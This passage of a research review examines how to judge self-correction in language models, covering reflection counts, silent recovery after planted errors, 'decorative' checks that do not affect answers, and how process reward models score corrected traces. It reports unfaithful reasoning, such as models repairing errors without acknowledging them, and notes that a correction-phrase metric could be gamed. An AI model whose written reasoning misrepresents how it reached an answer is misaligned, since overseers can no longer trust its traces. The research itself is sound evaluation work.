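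Even deciding whether a solution contained an error was difficult. Physicists and language models reviewed the solutions separately, and they agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the solutions both had reviewed. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. The reviewers also had access to the right answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that matched.

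### Why the published rates differ

The published rates range from about 1% to 69%, but they measure different things:

| Study | What counts as flawed | Models and questions | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | a load-bearing false claim | three leading models, hard physics | 1.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | any false claim | the same | 15.6% |
| Puduppully and colleagues | a trace that fails the program's checks | very small models, 15 to 23 operations | 0.5% to 31.6% |
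| *Reasoning Jury* | at least one minor defect | nemotron-3-super, competition mathematics | 32.9% |
| Advani | an average step score below 0.8 | models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mathematics, science and general knowledge | 50% to 69% |

In the physics study, changing only the definition shifts the rate twelvefold on the same solutions. The other comparisons also involve different models, questions and judges, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the definition.

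The studies also disagree about missing steps. Mang and colleagues regard an unexplained jump to the answer as one of the most serious flaws, and Wang, Yang and their co-authors also count it as a flaw. Under the physics study's rules, it might not count, because the answer the model jumps to is true. The guess in the train problem, for example, contains no false statement, so it would pass a check for false claims. The 1.3% figure may therefore leave out some lucky answers.

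The low rate leaves out unsupported jumps, and the high rates include harmless slips. A useful rate for judging corrections would count right answers that depend on a false step or lack an adequate derivation, but none of these studies reports exactly that.

### Whether corrected answers are more exposed

None of these studies separately measured how often corrected answers had flawed working. *Reasoning Jury* came closest. Wang, Singh and their co-authors returned the solutions with defects to nemotron-3-super, along with the jury's explanations, and told it to solve the problems again. It corrected 181 of 372 wrong answers, compared with 146 when it was given only the locations of the defects. The researchers graded these second attempts with the answer key and did not check the new working. If the corrected solutions had defects as often as the right first answers did, about 60 of the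 181 would contain at least one.

The true share could well be higher, because corrected answers come only from questions the model first got wrong, which tend to be harder. Wang, Yang et al. and Puduppully et al. both found more flawed working among right answers to harder problems. A higher share among corrected answers is an inference from those results, not a finding of any of these studies.

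The iGSM counts give an idea of how large the effect could be. On a test combining the problems with 15 and 23 operations, the model's first attempts would produce 6,423 right answers, 770 of them (12%) with invalid traces. If the model then made a fresh attempt at each of the 1,769 problems it got wrong, with the same rates of success and of invalid traces at each length, it would correct about 1,046 answers. Nearly all of these would be on the longer problems, and about 30% would have invalid traces. The share with invalid traces would more than double even though the model reasoned no worse on its second attempt.

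Repeated attempts add to this effect by bringing in more hard questions. For a given question, let *s* be the probability that one attempt reaches the right answer soundly, and *u* the probability that it gets there through flawed working. If the attempts are independent and stop at the first right answer, the chance that this answer is flawed is

*u* / (*s* + *u*)

For a given question, the share of right answers reached through flawed working doesn't depend on the number of attempts. But with more attempts, more questions with a low *s*, the chance of reaching the right answer through sound working, end up among the right answers. When *s* is 1% and *u*, the chance of reaching it through flawed working, is 4%, a single attempt is right 5% of the time. Fifteen attempts produce a right answer 54% of the time, and four out of five of those answers come from flawed working.

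Some questions seem prone to flawed solutions. Mang and colleagues picked out 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never through sound working. Flawed working also accounted for some of the right answers from much stronger models: 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The study had no comparison set of ordinary questions of similar difficulty, so it isn't clear how unusual these rates are.

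Seeing the earlier working during a revision could also raise or lower *s* and *u*. A critique that finds the real error should make a sound solution more likely. But a model that keeps most of its old working and changes only the answer will produce more silent switches. Many of the retries in Verma's programming experiment were nearly identical to the failed attempt. In Advani's study, asking small models to criticize and correct their reasoning slightly lowered their average step scores in most settings, but those averages include answers that did not change.

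If corrected answers had flawed working more often than right answers from fresh attempts at the same questions, the revision would be the likely cause.

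## Corrections within a single chain of thought

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before its final answer. Within that trace, it can reach an answer, recheck it and replace it before the user sees anything. On the train problem, the trace might read: "The speed is 50 km/h, so the distance is 200 km. Wait, 150 ÷ 2.5 is 60, so the distance is 240 km." A program that grades only the final answer would record this as a correct first answer with no correction.

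Searching traces for phrases such as "wait" is an unreliable way to find these corrections. A model can write "wait" before it repairs an error, repeats a correct calculation, or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Models also pick up the word from their training data. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in collections of training examples. The median example contained none in five ordinary collections, but 170 in OpenThoughts3, a collection of traces written by reasoning models. A model trained on such traces will often write "wait", whether or not it has found a mistake.

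### Comparing the first answer in a trace with the last

Comparing the answers within a trace is more informative. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this for eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, with 3,427 traces per model. Another language model received the question and the trace and listed every line that stated an answer or came within a trivial step of one. It did not have to solve the problem or judge the answers. A program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates found in a sample of 100 traces.

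Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and classify it by what happened to the answer:

| Change | Example from the train problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| right, then right | 240, then 240 | confirms |
| wrong, then the same wrong answer | 200, then 200 | confirms |
| wrong, then a different wrong answer | 200, then 220 | changes without correcting |
| wrong, then right | 200, then 240 | corrects |
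| right, then wrong | 240, then 200 | spoils |

Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and corrections usually made up less than 2%.

The 2% is the share of all reflections that were corrections. That total includes reflections on right answers and every repetition, so the 2% doesn't measure how often the models corrected their errors. Suppose a trace gives 200, then the right answer, 240, and then repeats 240 twice while checking it. The model has corrected its only error, but only one of its three reflections is a correction. With ten more repetitions, it would be one in 13. The models often repeated themselves, and they gave more candidate answers on easy tests than on hard ones, where they had more to correct.

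Accuracy is a better measure of what the reflections achieved. Across the eight models, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, although the text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48% of the tokens. The gain was small partly because most first candidates were right. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 84.7% on its final answers. If its gain was within that range, 17 to 19% of its first candidates were wrong. It corrected at least 8% of those if its gain was at the bottom of the range, and at least 19% if it was at the top.

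This method misses corrections that come before any answer. If a model writes "The speed is 50. Wait, it's 60" and then calculates 240, its first candidate is already right. Some correct first candidates may therefore result from earlier self-correction.

A change from a wrong answer to a right one may just be a fresh solution, as it may be in a second turn. To test this, an experimenter could cut traces off right after a wrong first candidate answer, let the model continue, and compare its success rate with that of new traces on the same questions.

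Kang and colleagues also examined whether training on reflections teaches a model to correct itself. They made sets of traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on equal amounts of text from each set. Training on traces with six candidates instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3.

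In another experiment, the share of training traces that contained a correction ranged from none to all. The chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed at about 4% for one model and 5 to 6% for the other. Training on examples of corrections apparently did not make these models better at correcting, at least with training sets of about 6,000 problems.

### Changes of strategy

A model can also change its approach before it reaches any answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for these changes in over a million traces. Most of the traces came from three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that they trained by rewarding right answers. All three worked on competition math problems from the MATH-500 test. The smallest also worked on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides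 vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car.

A program searched each trace for a cue such as "wait" or "I misread". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had really revised its plan, and unclear cases counted as no shift. On 20 test traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time, but pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time. The annotators' instructions excluded minor arithmetic fixes, so the repair in the train problem would probably not have counted.

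Shifts occurred in 6.3% of traces, usually with lower accuracy. The results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were:

| Task | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| MATH-500 | 320,000 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

Across the three tasks, this model was right in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without. That comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On MATH-500, traces with a shift did worse by 18 percentage points, but the gap shrank to about 8 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for differences between problems. On crosswords, traces with a shift did better, though after the same adjustment the difference could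 have been due to chance.

Even the 8-point gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm. Models may change strategy mostly when an attempt is going badly, and many of those attempts would have failed anyway. Measuring the effect would require continuing the same trace twice, once with the old method and once with a new one.

The results may also not apply well to models that write long traces. The mathematics prompt limited responses to 750 tokens, whereas Qwen3-8B averaged 5,755 tokens on MATH-500 in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. A model that starts again halfway through such a short response may reach the limit before it finishes. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and found shifts in about 5% of its MATH-500 traces. Those traces were again less accurate than the rest. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without a shift was only 54%,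 compared with 97.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B in the other study, so the set-up probably lowered its accuracy.

### Prompting a model to reconsider

Reconsideration did help when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked for it. They gave the model each question a second time, with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. These counts imply that it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about the same share of its right ones, so its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

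The 8.4 points are an average over all the traces. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In a somewhat larger set of traces, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points in the rest. The most uncertain traces had more errors to correct, but their net gain was also larger as a share of errors, at 19% compared with 9% for the rest.

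It is less clear that uncertainty itself made the difference. In a small test of the fully trained model, higher uncertainty strongly predicted success after the prompt to reconsider. But it did not in the larger set of mathematics traces once the analysis accounted for the problem and the first result.

The effect also varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on a subset of the mathematics traces, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2. Without a fresh-draw control, it isn't clear how much of the gains came from the extra attempt.

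### Silent recovery

A model can also recover from an error without any visible correction. In the silent switch, the model writes that the speed is 50 km/h and then uses 60. As it writes each token, it can draw on the question and the whole trace so far, so it may work out the right speed without writing the calculation down.

The distinction between open and silent recovery comes from Yee and colleagues, who call the two faithful and unfaithful. They took valid solutions to arithmetic word problems, changed a number on which the answer depended, deleted everything after it, and had the model that wrote the solution continue from there. In one experiment, they made the number too large by either 1 or 101. Annotators then read the results by hand. For GSM8K, the shares of all responses were:

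| Model | Planted error | Recovered | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | +1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | +101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

The paper defines a faithful recovery as one that identifies the error, but the annotators also counted traces that redid the calculation, or stated the right number immediately after the wrong one, without mentioning a mistake. The share of recoveries that don't acknowledge an error may therefore be higher than the figures in the last column.

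All three models recovered more often from large errors. GPT-4's additional recoveries were faithful, while nearly all of Llama's and all of Claude's were unfaithful. Yee and colleagues take these differences as evidence that faithful and unfaithful recovery have distinct mechanisms. That is plausible, but the two rates are not independent. GPT-4 recovered faithfully from 81% of the large errors, so it could have recovered unfaithfully from at most 19%, and its unfaithful rate had to fall from the 28% for smaller errors.

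The prompt also affected whether Claude acknowledged errors. When the prompt included an instruction to notice and fix any mistakes, faithful recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%, and unfaithful ones fell from 66% to 61%. So when a model doesn't acknowledge an error in its trace, that is weak evidence that it couldn't have.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* examined unedited traces from five models solving mathematics and physics problems. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for mistakes that a later step fixed without comment. Claude flagged at most 2.1% of the correct answers on any test, and at most 0.12% on GSM8K.

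The researchers have little direct evidence that the models had memorized these questions. They show only that two models recalled the wording of problems from a different source, the Putnam mathematics competition. One of the flagged traces also has a simpler explanation than memorization. GPT-4o had to work out how many bananas were in a basket, given that there were twice as many as the 70 already eaten. It wrote *y* = 2 × *y*, and two steps later *y* = 2 × 70 = 140. This looks like a slip in writing the equation, which the model could correct from the question.

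The low rates are consistent with the high ones for planted errors because the denominators differ. Every trace in the planted experiment contained an error, but most of the unedited traces probably did not. If 4% of right answers had an error in a step that mattered, a silent-recovery rate of 2% would mean that the model recovered from half of those errors without mentioning them. The search covered only models that do not write long reasoning traces, and it relied on one language model to find the errors, so it can't establish how common silent recovery is in reasoning models.

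### Whether a stated check affected the answer

Suppose a model calculates a distance of 240 km in its trace and adds, "Check: 240 ÷ 60 = 4 hours, which matches the question." The check is valid, but the model might have given the same answer without it. If so, the check doesn't faithfully describe how the model decided on its answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test for this by making small random changes to the numbers in a step. They then cut the trace off after that step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives the same answer as it did with the full trace.

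They run the test twice, once with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second run is necessary because a check can repeat information that the trace already contains. In the train example, the probability of answering 240 might be:

| Earlier steps | With the original check | With the altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
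| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The check hardly matters with the original steps, but with the altered steps the model relies on it to get back to 240. The step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences, here 0.255. If the differences were 0.002 and 0.004, the score would be 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a very low score decorative and use 0.005 as the cut-off when they count them.

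A later version of their paper includes models from 2026. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

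Models may ignore a correct check even when they are able to use it. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between a model's internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added that difference to its activity as it processed checks it had previously ignored. At best, the model then reached the right answer in about 51% of these cases.

A useful check can still score low, because checking a right answer usually leaves it unchanged, even if the same check would have caught a wrong one. Silent recovery can also lower the score. If someone changes "150 ÷ 2.5 = 60" to "150 ÷ 2.5 = 61" and the model keeps using 60 without mentioning the error, the answer stays the same and the step looks decorative, although the model may have processed it closely. The measured share of decorative steps therefore probably includes some that the model did process.

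Another test is to remove steps. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps, accuracy fell quickly. The score therefore helps identify the text a model needs for its answer.

Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognize candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as the first one appeared. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, with 30% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled. Some of the loss may have come from stopping too early, when the small model mistook an intermediate result for an answer. Even so, a drop of this size suggests that the text after the first candidate answer, which rarely changes that answer, can correct a substantial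 share of a strong model's few errors.

A third approach leaves the trace unchanged and marks which earlier steps each step of the written argument uses. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) represents traces as graphs of these dependencies. In the repaired train solution, the distance of 240 km depends on the speed of 60, which depends on the two numbers in the question. The old speed of 50 leads only to the abandoned answer. A reader can then see that the new answer does not depend on the error.

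The search for silent recoveries in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also had to establish which steps the answer depended on, because a mistake in an unused step requires no recovery. One flagged trace shows how a judge can get this wrong. The problem was how far outside the reach of a dragon's flames someone could stand and still hit it with a javelin. Llama 3.3 70B remarked that the thrower would have to be at least 1 foot outside the flames' range of 1,000 feet, then correctly subtracted 1,000 from her throwing range of 1,200 feet. The judge called the remark a mistake but also noted that the calculation did not use it.

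Following the argument shows which steps the text depends on, but not which steps the model relied on. The check "240 ÷ 60 = 4" looks dispensable on a graph of the argument because it comes after the answer and no later step uses it. But if the check had failed, the model might have gone back and changed the answer. A calculation can also be essential to the written argument even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Only an experiment that changes or removes a step can show whether the model relied on it.

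### What planted errors reveal

Planting an error in a trace ensures that the trace contains one and lets the experimenter choose its place and size. Tsui used planted errors to separate two reasons why a model might fail to correct a mistake. It may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. If a model corrects the statement only when it comes from the user, lack of knowledge can't explain why the model fails to correct it in its own response.

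A model's "blind spot" is 1 minus the ratio of its success rate on errors that appear to be its own to its success rate on the user's errors. A model that reached the right answer after 28% of the errors that appeared to be its own and 80% of the user's would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to mistakes in multi-step mathematics. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a blind spot, of 41.4%.

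Part of this gap may arise because the model can start a new response and solve the problem from scratch when the error is in the user's message. When the error is in its own response, it has to continue from the wrong working, and in the 1 + 1 example it ended its turn. Tsui scores only the final answer, so a new solution counts as much as a correction. The result shows that the models could often have given the right answer, but not that they recognized the error.

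Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Supplying the word can therefore lead a model to correct an error, even though "wait" is weak evidence that a model has corrected one. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. All three words suggest that something is wrong, and they also keep the model writing. Adding a neutral word instead would help separate these effects.

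Recovery also depends on where the planted error appears. Yee and colleagues altered three kinds of number in GPT-4's solutions to GSM8K problems. GPT-4 recovered from 95% of errors in numbers that appeared correctly earlier in the question or working, since it could look them up. It recovered from 79% of errors in newly calculated numbers, but from only 26% when the wrong number had already appeared twice. Experiments that stop the trace immediately after the first error may therefore overestimate how often models recover from errors they have already built on.

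A model's own mistakes differ from planted ones in other ways. Researchers usually plant an error by changing a number in an otherwise sound solution from a model that has already solved the problem. A natural error can come from misreading the question or choosing the wrong method, and the model may have nothing better to replace it with. Yee and colleagues examined 74 incorrect solutions that GPT-4 had written without interference, and only 7 contained the kind of error they had planted, a calculation error that carried through the working.

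Tsui also tested natural errors, taken from mathematical and factual answers that the models had left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these errors when they were presented as coming from an outside source. The models had the knowledge to correct the errors they caught but had not used it. For the rest, they may not have known the right answer, or may have failed to notice the error whether it was presented as their own or as someone else's. The sample excluded errors that the models had corrected on their own, so the share they can catch among all natural errors could be higher.

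## What a check of the reasoning steps must specify

Two careful readers can disagree about whether the same trace is sound, because they divide it into different steps or hold those steps to different standards. An evaluator therefore has to settle several questions before scoring any revisions. Suppose a hotel charges £80 a night, takes 25% off for stays of three nights, and adds 10% tax to the reduced price. Asked what three nights cost, a model answers:

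1. 25% of 80 is 25, so a night costs £55.
2. Three nights cost £165.
3. The tax is £16.50.
4. The total is £181.50.

The discount should be £20. That makes the price £60 a night, or £180 for three nights, and £198 with £18 of tax.

### Choices to make before scoring

Line 1 states both the size of the discount and the new price, so an evaluator could count it as one step or two. The share of steps with sound arithmetic is 75% if line 1 counts as one step and 80% if it counts as two, and only the second count passes the cut-off of 0.8 that Advani used.

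Yeadon and colleagues avoided much of this problem by telling the models to number their steps and perform one logical operation in each. This makes errors easier to locate, but it may also discourage the false starts and rechecks that researchers need to observe when studying self-correction. Reasoning models normally write long traces without numbered steps. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, divided such traces at line breaks. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that dividing at blank lines breaks up connected reasoning and produces too many fragments. They removed the line breaks and had a language model divide the text into complete units of reasoning.

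The evaluator also has to define what counts as an error. The multiplication in line 2 of the hotel answer is correct (3 × 55 = 165), but three nights do not cost £165. A checker will find one error by asking whether each line follows from the one before, but four by asking whether each line is true. To judge a correction, it helps to record that line 1 introduces the error and that lines 2 to 4 are wrong because of it. A revision that keeps the same method has to change all four lines.

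Deciding how much justification a solution may leave out is harder. Counting only false claims as errors, as Yeadon and colleagues do, is too lenient for corrected answers, because it would accept "The total is £198" with no working. Requiring every detail would be too strict, because it would reject a solution for not showing that 3 × 60 is 180. A workable compromise is to let the model skip only what a reader could fill in with one routine operation on values already stated. Without a limit like this, a capable checker could justify any right answer by solving the problem itself.

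Models also try approaches and then drop them. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, applying conservation of energy correctly and then abandoning the approach is not an error, but applying it incorrectly is. In a trial run, this kind of exploration caused more disagreement among their annotators than anything else.

A check of whether a correction is sound should count a false claim in an abandoned attempt only if the final argument depends on it, directly or indirectly. Suppose a problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation, and an error in an abandoned attempt leads the model to reject 3. The final list depends on that error, even if the model never mentions 3 again.

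A checker can test whether an argument depends on an error by replacing the false claim with the true one and rereading the rest. The argument depends on the error if the answer changes or a later step no longer follows. In the hotel answer, none of the later lines follow once 25 is replaced with 20. A remark that all hotels charge 10% tax would be false but harmless, because the question states the rate.

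### The first-false-step rule

Judging which errors matter can be difficult, and Yeadon and colleagues avoided it by recording only the earliest step that contains a false statement. In one of their examples, step 2 of a solution has a body falling from a height of 2R, although the height given in the problem is R. The annotator records step 2, even though a separate mistake about a displacement at step 7 determines the final number.

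This rule gives annotators a single location to agree on in each trace. It also suits short traces, where the steps after an error usually build on the error. Many developers similarly use a wrong solution only up to its first error when they train process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

The rule fails when a trace corrects itself. Suppose the hotel answer continued: "Wait, 25% of 80 is 20. A night costs £60, three nights cost £180, the tax is £18, and the total is £198." The first false step would still be line 1, just as if the model had stopped at £181.50. A trace can correct itself only after making an error, so under this rule no self-correcting trace can count as sound. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a method for training process reward models based on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if all its steps are. That principle also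 excludes every trace that corrects itself.

The effect on published rates can be large. In the physics study, the share with an error falls from 15.6% to 10.4% after leaving out the eight right-answer solutions in which the error was later repaired or was part of an abandoned attempt. The rule distorts rates less in a second turn, where a checker can judge the revision as a separate text.

Process reward models trained in the usual way also tend to reject corrected traces. Yang, He and colleagues tested three of them on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected.

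| Process reward model | Accepted, no errors | Accepted, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang, He and their co-authors propose two rules for the steps after an error. A step that builds on the error also counts as wrong ("error propagation"). A step that corrects the error, or starts a new, error-free approach, counts as right ("error cessation"). Under these rules, lines 1 to 4 of the extended hotel answer would count as wrong and everything after "Wait" would count as right.

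A check should record a mistake even if the model later repairs it. The labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. A check can still accept the trace as a whole by removing retracted material and judging only the argument that remains, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does.

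An evaluator using that approach must define what counts as a retraction. If a model writes that a night costs £55 and then uses £60 without comment, it has not retracted the £55. Removing the £55 would hide the contradiction and leave the £60 without a derivation. A checker should remove a step only if the model rejects it in the trace, derives a replacement, or abandons the approach it belongs to.

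### A criterion that uses both traces

The checker needs to read the first trace as well as the revision, because someone who reads only the revision can judge whether it is sound but can't tell whether the model repaired its old mistake or avoided it. Within a single chain of thought, the checker can treat everything after the first wrong candidate answer as the revision. Corrections made before any candidate answer should be counted separately, because the model had not yet given a wrong answer.

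The checker then works through five questions:

1. Which load-bearing errors does the first trace contain, and which later steps inherit them?
2. Does the revision replace each of these errors, or bypass it by reaching the answer another way?
3. Did the model recompute every inherited value that the revision still uses?
4. Does the revision contain a new load-bearing error?
5. Does the final answer follow from the revised working?

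The checker should answer the first question before reading the revision, because the revision may misidentify the faulty step. A trace can also have more than one error that affects the answer. In the example of the falling body, correcting the height would still leave the displacement wrong.

Together with a comparison of the final answer against the key, these questions separate four outcomes:

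| Outcome | Original error | Revised working | Final answer | Supported correction? | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair | located and replaced | recomputed and sound | right | yes | yes |
| Sound fresh solution | bypassed | new and sound | right | yes | not shown |
| Unsupported right answer | kept, replaced or bypassed | missing, or does not lead to the answer | right | no | only if located |
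| Sound repair, later slip | located and replaced | sound until a new error | wrong | no | yes |

The last two columns answer different questions, and a study should report both. Suppose the model revises its hotel answer in one of these ways:

- Late slip: "25% of 80 is 20, not 25, so a night costs £60. Three nights cost £180 and the tax is £18. The total is £188."
- Old tax: "25% of 80 is 20, not 25, so a night costs £60. Three nights cost £180. With the tax of £16.50, the total is £198."
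- New method: "Guests pay 75% of the full price plus 10% tax, so the total is 3 × 80 × 0.75 × 1.1 = £198."

In the late slip, the model finds the error, replaces it and recomputes the price and the tax, but then adds 180 and 18 incorrectly. The user still gets a wrong bill, so this is not a supported correction. But the model did find its mistake, which a count of right answers would not show.

The old-tax revision starts with the same repair and ends with the right total, £198. But the model kept the tax from its first answer, and 180 + 16.50 is 196.50. The model located the original error, but its answer is an unsupported right answer because nothing in the working leads to £198. A checker who read only the revision's first sentence would have called it a targeted repair.

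The new method is a sound fresh solution, but it never mentions the £25 discount, so it does not show that the model noticed the mistake. Someone counting only final answers would credit both the old tax and the new method, although only the new method is a supported correction. Only the late slip and the old tax show that the model found its error.

### What three existing schemes check

Long and colleagues count a step as a successful repair only if an earlier result is wrong and the step makes a genuine attempt to check or repair it. The step must also reveal the error and replace the wrong result with a correct one, without introducing a new error. They classify steps that mainly propose or compare methods separately, as strategy exploration.

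*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies corrections by what prompted them. A correction is reactive if it follows explicit evidence of an error, such as a negative length or a contradiction, and proactive if it starts from doubt alone. *MatSciBench* instead classifies successful corrections by the kind of error the model fixed.

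If each hotel revision followed the first answer in one trace, the schemes would probably give these verdicts:

| Scheme | Late slip | Old tax | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not corrected | corrected | corrected |
| Long and colleagues | successful repair | successful repair | strategy exploration |
| Kim and colleagues | not counted | proactive correction | not counted |
| *MatSciBench* | not corrected | corrected, calculation error | corrected, category unclear |
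| Supported correction | no | no | yes |

Under Long and colleagues' conditions, the verdicts depend on how the revision is divided into steps. If the sentence that replaces 25 with 20 is its own step, it meets all the conditions in both of the first two revisions. If the whole revision is one step, the later errors disqualify it. The judge, GPT-5, receives an earlier step, the step in question and several later lines, which may not show whether the final answer uses the repaired value.

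The scheme also does not check whether a change of strategy replaced a wrong argument with a sound one. When a human expert classified 1,000 reflections, 518 were changes of strategy, 428 confirmed an earlier result and 54 corrected one.

Long and colleagues found that 85 to 95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier results. Their labelling instructions call these rechecks "unsuccessful" even when the earlier result was right. This suits their purpose of finding rechecks that a model could skip, but it means the success rate doesn't measure how well a model finds errors. A model that rechecks 100 results, ten of them wrong, and repairs all ten has a success rate of only 10%.

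Other schemes do credit confirmations. *THINK-Bench* (2025) accepts a reflection that reaches a correct conclusion and uses a new insight to find a mistake or verify the earlier result. It rejects reflections that merely repeat earlier work or propose a new analysis without carrying it out. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that 30 to 40% of reflections were valid. That figure can be compared with the 5 to 15% of rechecks that made corrections in the study by Long and colleagues only if both studies treat confirmations the same way.

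Kim and colleagues divide corrections by why the model went back to its earlier work. In four reasoning models, 65 to 78% of the corrections they found were reactive and 22 to 35% were proactive. A model that reacts only to contradictions will miss an error like the £25 discount, which never produces an impossible result.

GPT-5 looked for these corrections only in responses with right answers, and it had the reference answer. A correction counted if the model recognized a wrong approach or significant mistake, abandoned it, and then reached the right answer by another approach. The late slip could not qualify, because its answer is wrong. The old tax probably would, although a strict judge might object that the method stayed the same. The instructions don't tell GPT-5 to check whether the reasoning after the correction is sound.

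Kim and colleagues also sampled 80 responses per model in which the model expressed doubt without explicit evidence. On average, the reasoning was wrong at that point in 24.4% of cases. This figure measures how often the doubt was warranted, but not whether it led the model to the faulty step.

In *MatSciBench*, most successful corrections fixed formula, calculation or conceptual errors. Another 3.5% (about 8 of the 233 improved answers) fixed errors in answer extraction, which may not have been reasoning errors. The classification doesn't show that the new answer follows from the repair. The old-tax revision would count as a successful correction of a calculation error, although its own calculation is wrong. The benchmark also accepts numerical answers within 5% of the reference, so the revision would have passed even if it had added its own figures correctly and answered £196.50.

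A fourth measure, the "self-correction rate" in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, is the share of right answers among solutions that contain a correction phrase from a fixed list. It doesn't examine the repair, so a model could raise its rate by adding such a phrase to solutions that were already correct. The paper also reports the share of wrong steps that the model flags, which is better evidence of error detection but doesn't show whether the repair worked.

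### When a program can do the checking

A program can check reasoning steps exactly if both the problem and the working are written in a form with fixed rules, as in iGSM's artificial word problems. It can also check an entire formal proof, because every line must follow from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

Only part of this is possible with ordinary word problems. A calculator could catch the bad sum in the late slip, and the one in the old-tax revision if a program first worked out which numbers the model was adding. But it would accept "10% of 240 is 24" from a model that taxed the full price of £240 instead of the reduced price. To catch that mistake, someone has to translate the question into formulas, and the translation can be wrong. Formal proofs have the same weakness, because a program can verify a proof even if the formal statement doesn't match the original question.

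For some tasks, such as satisfiability and graph colouring, a program can verify a solution without reading the reasoning. A claim that no solution exists is harder to check because there is no solution to test, so a checker needs a proof or an exhaustive search. When the answer is itself a program, running it on test cases is a weaker check, since it may fail on other inputs.

A direct check of the solution shows that the new answer is right, but not that the model found its error. Many subjects lack even this check. *MatSciBench* points out that checking an answer in materials science often takes nearly the same knowledge and care as solving the problem. The hotel question is a small example, because the obvious way to check £198 is to calculate the bill again.

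### Why good structure does not show that an argument is sound

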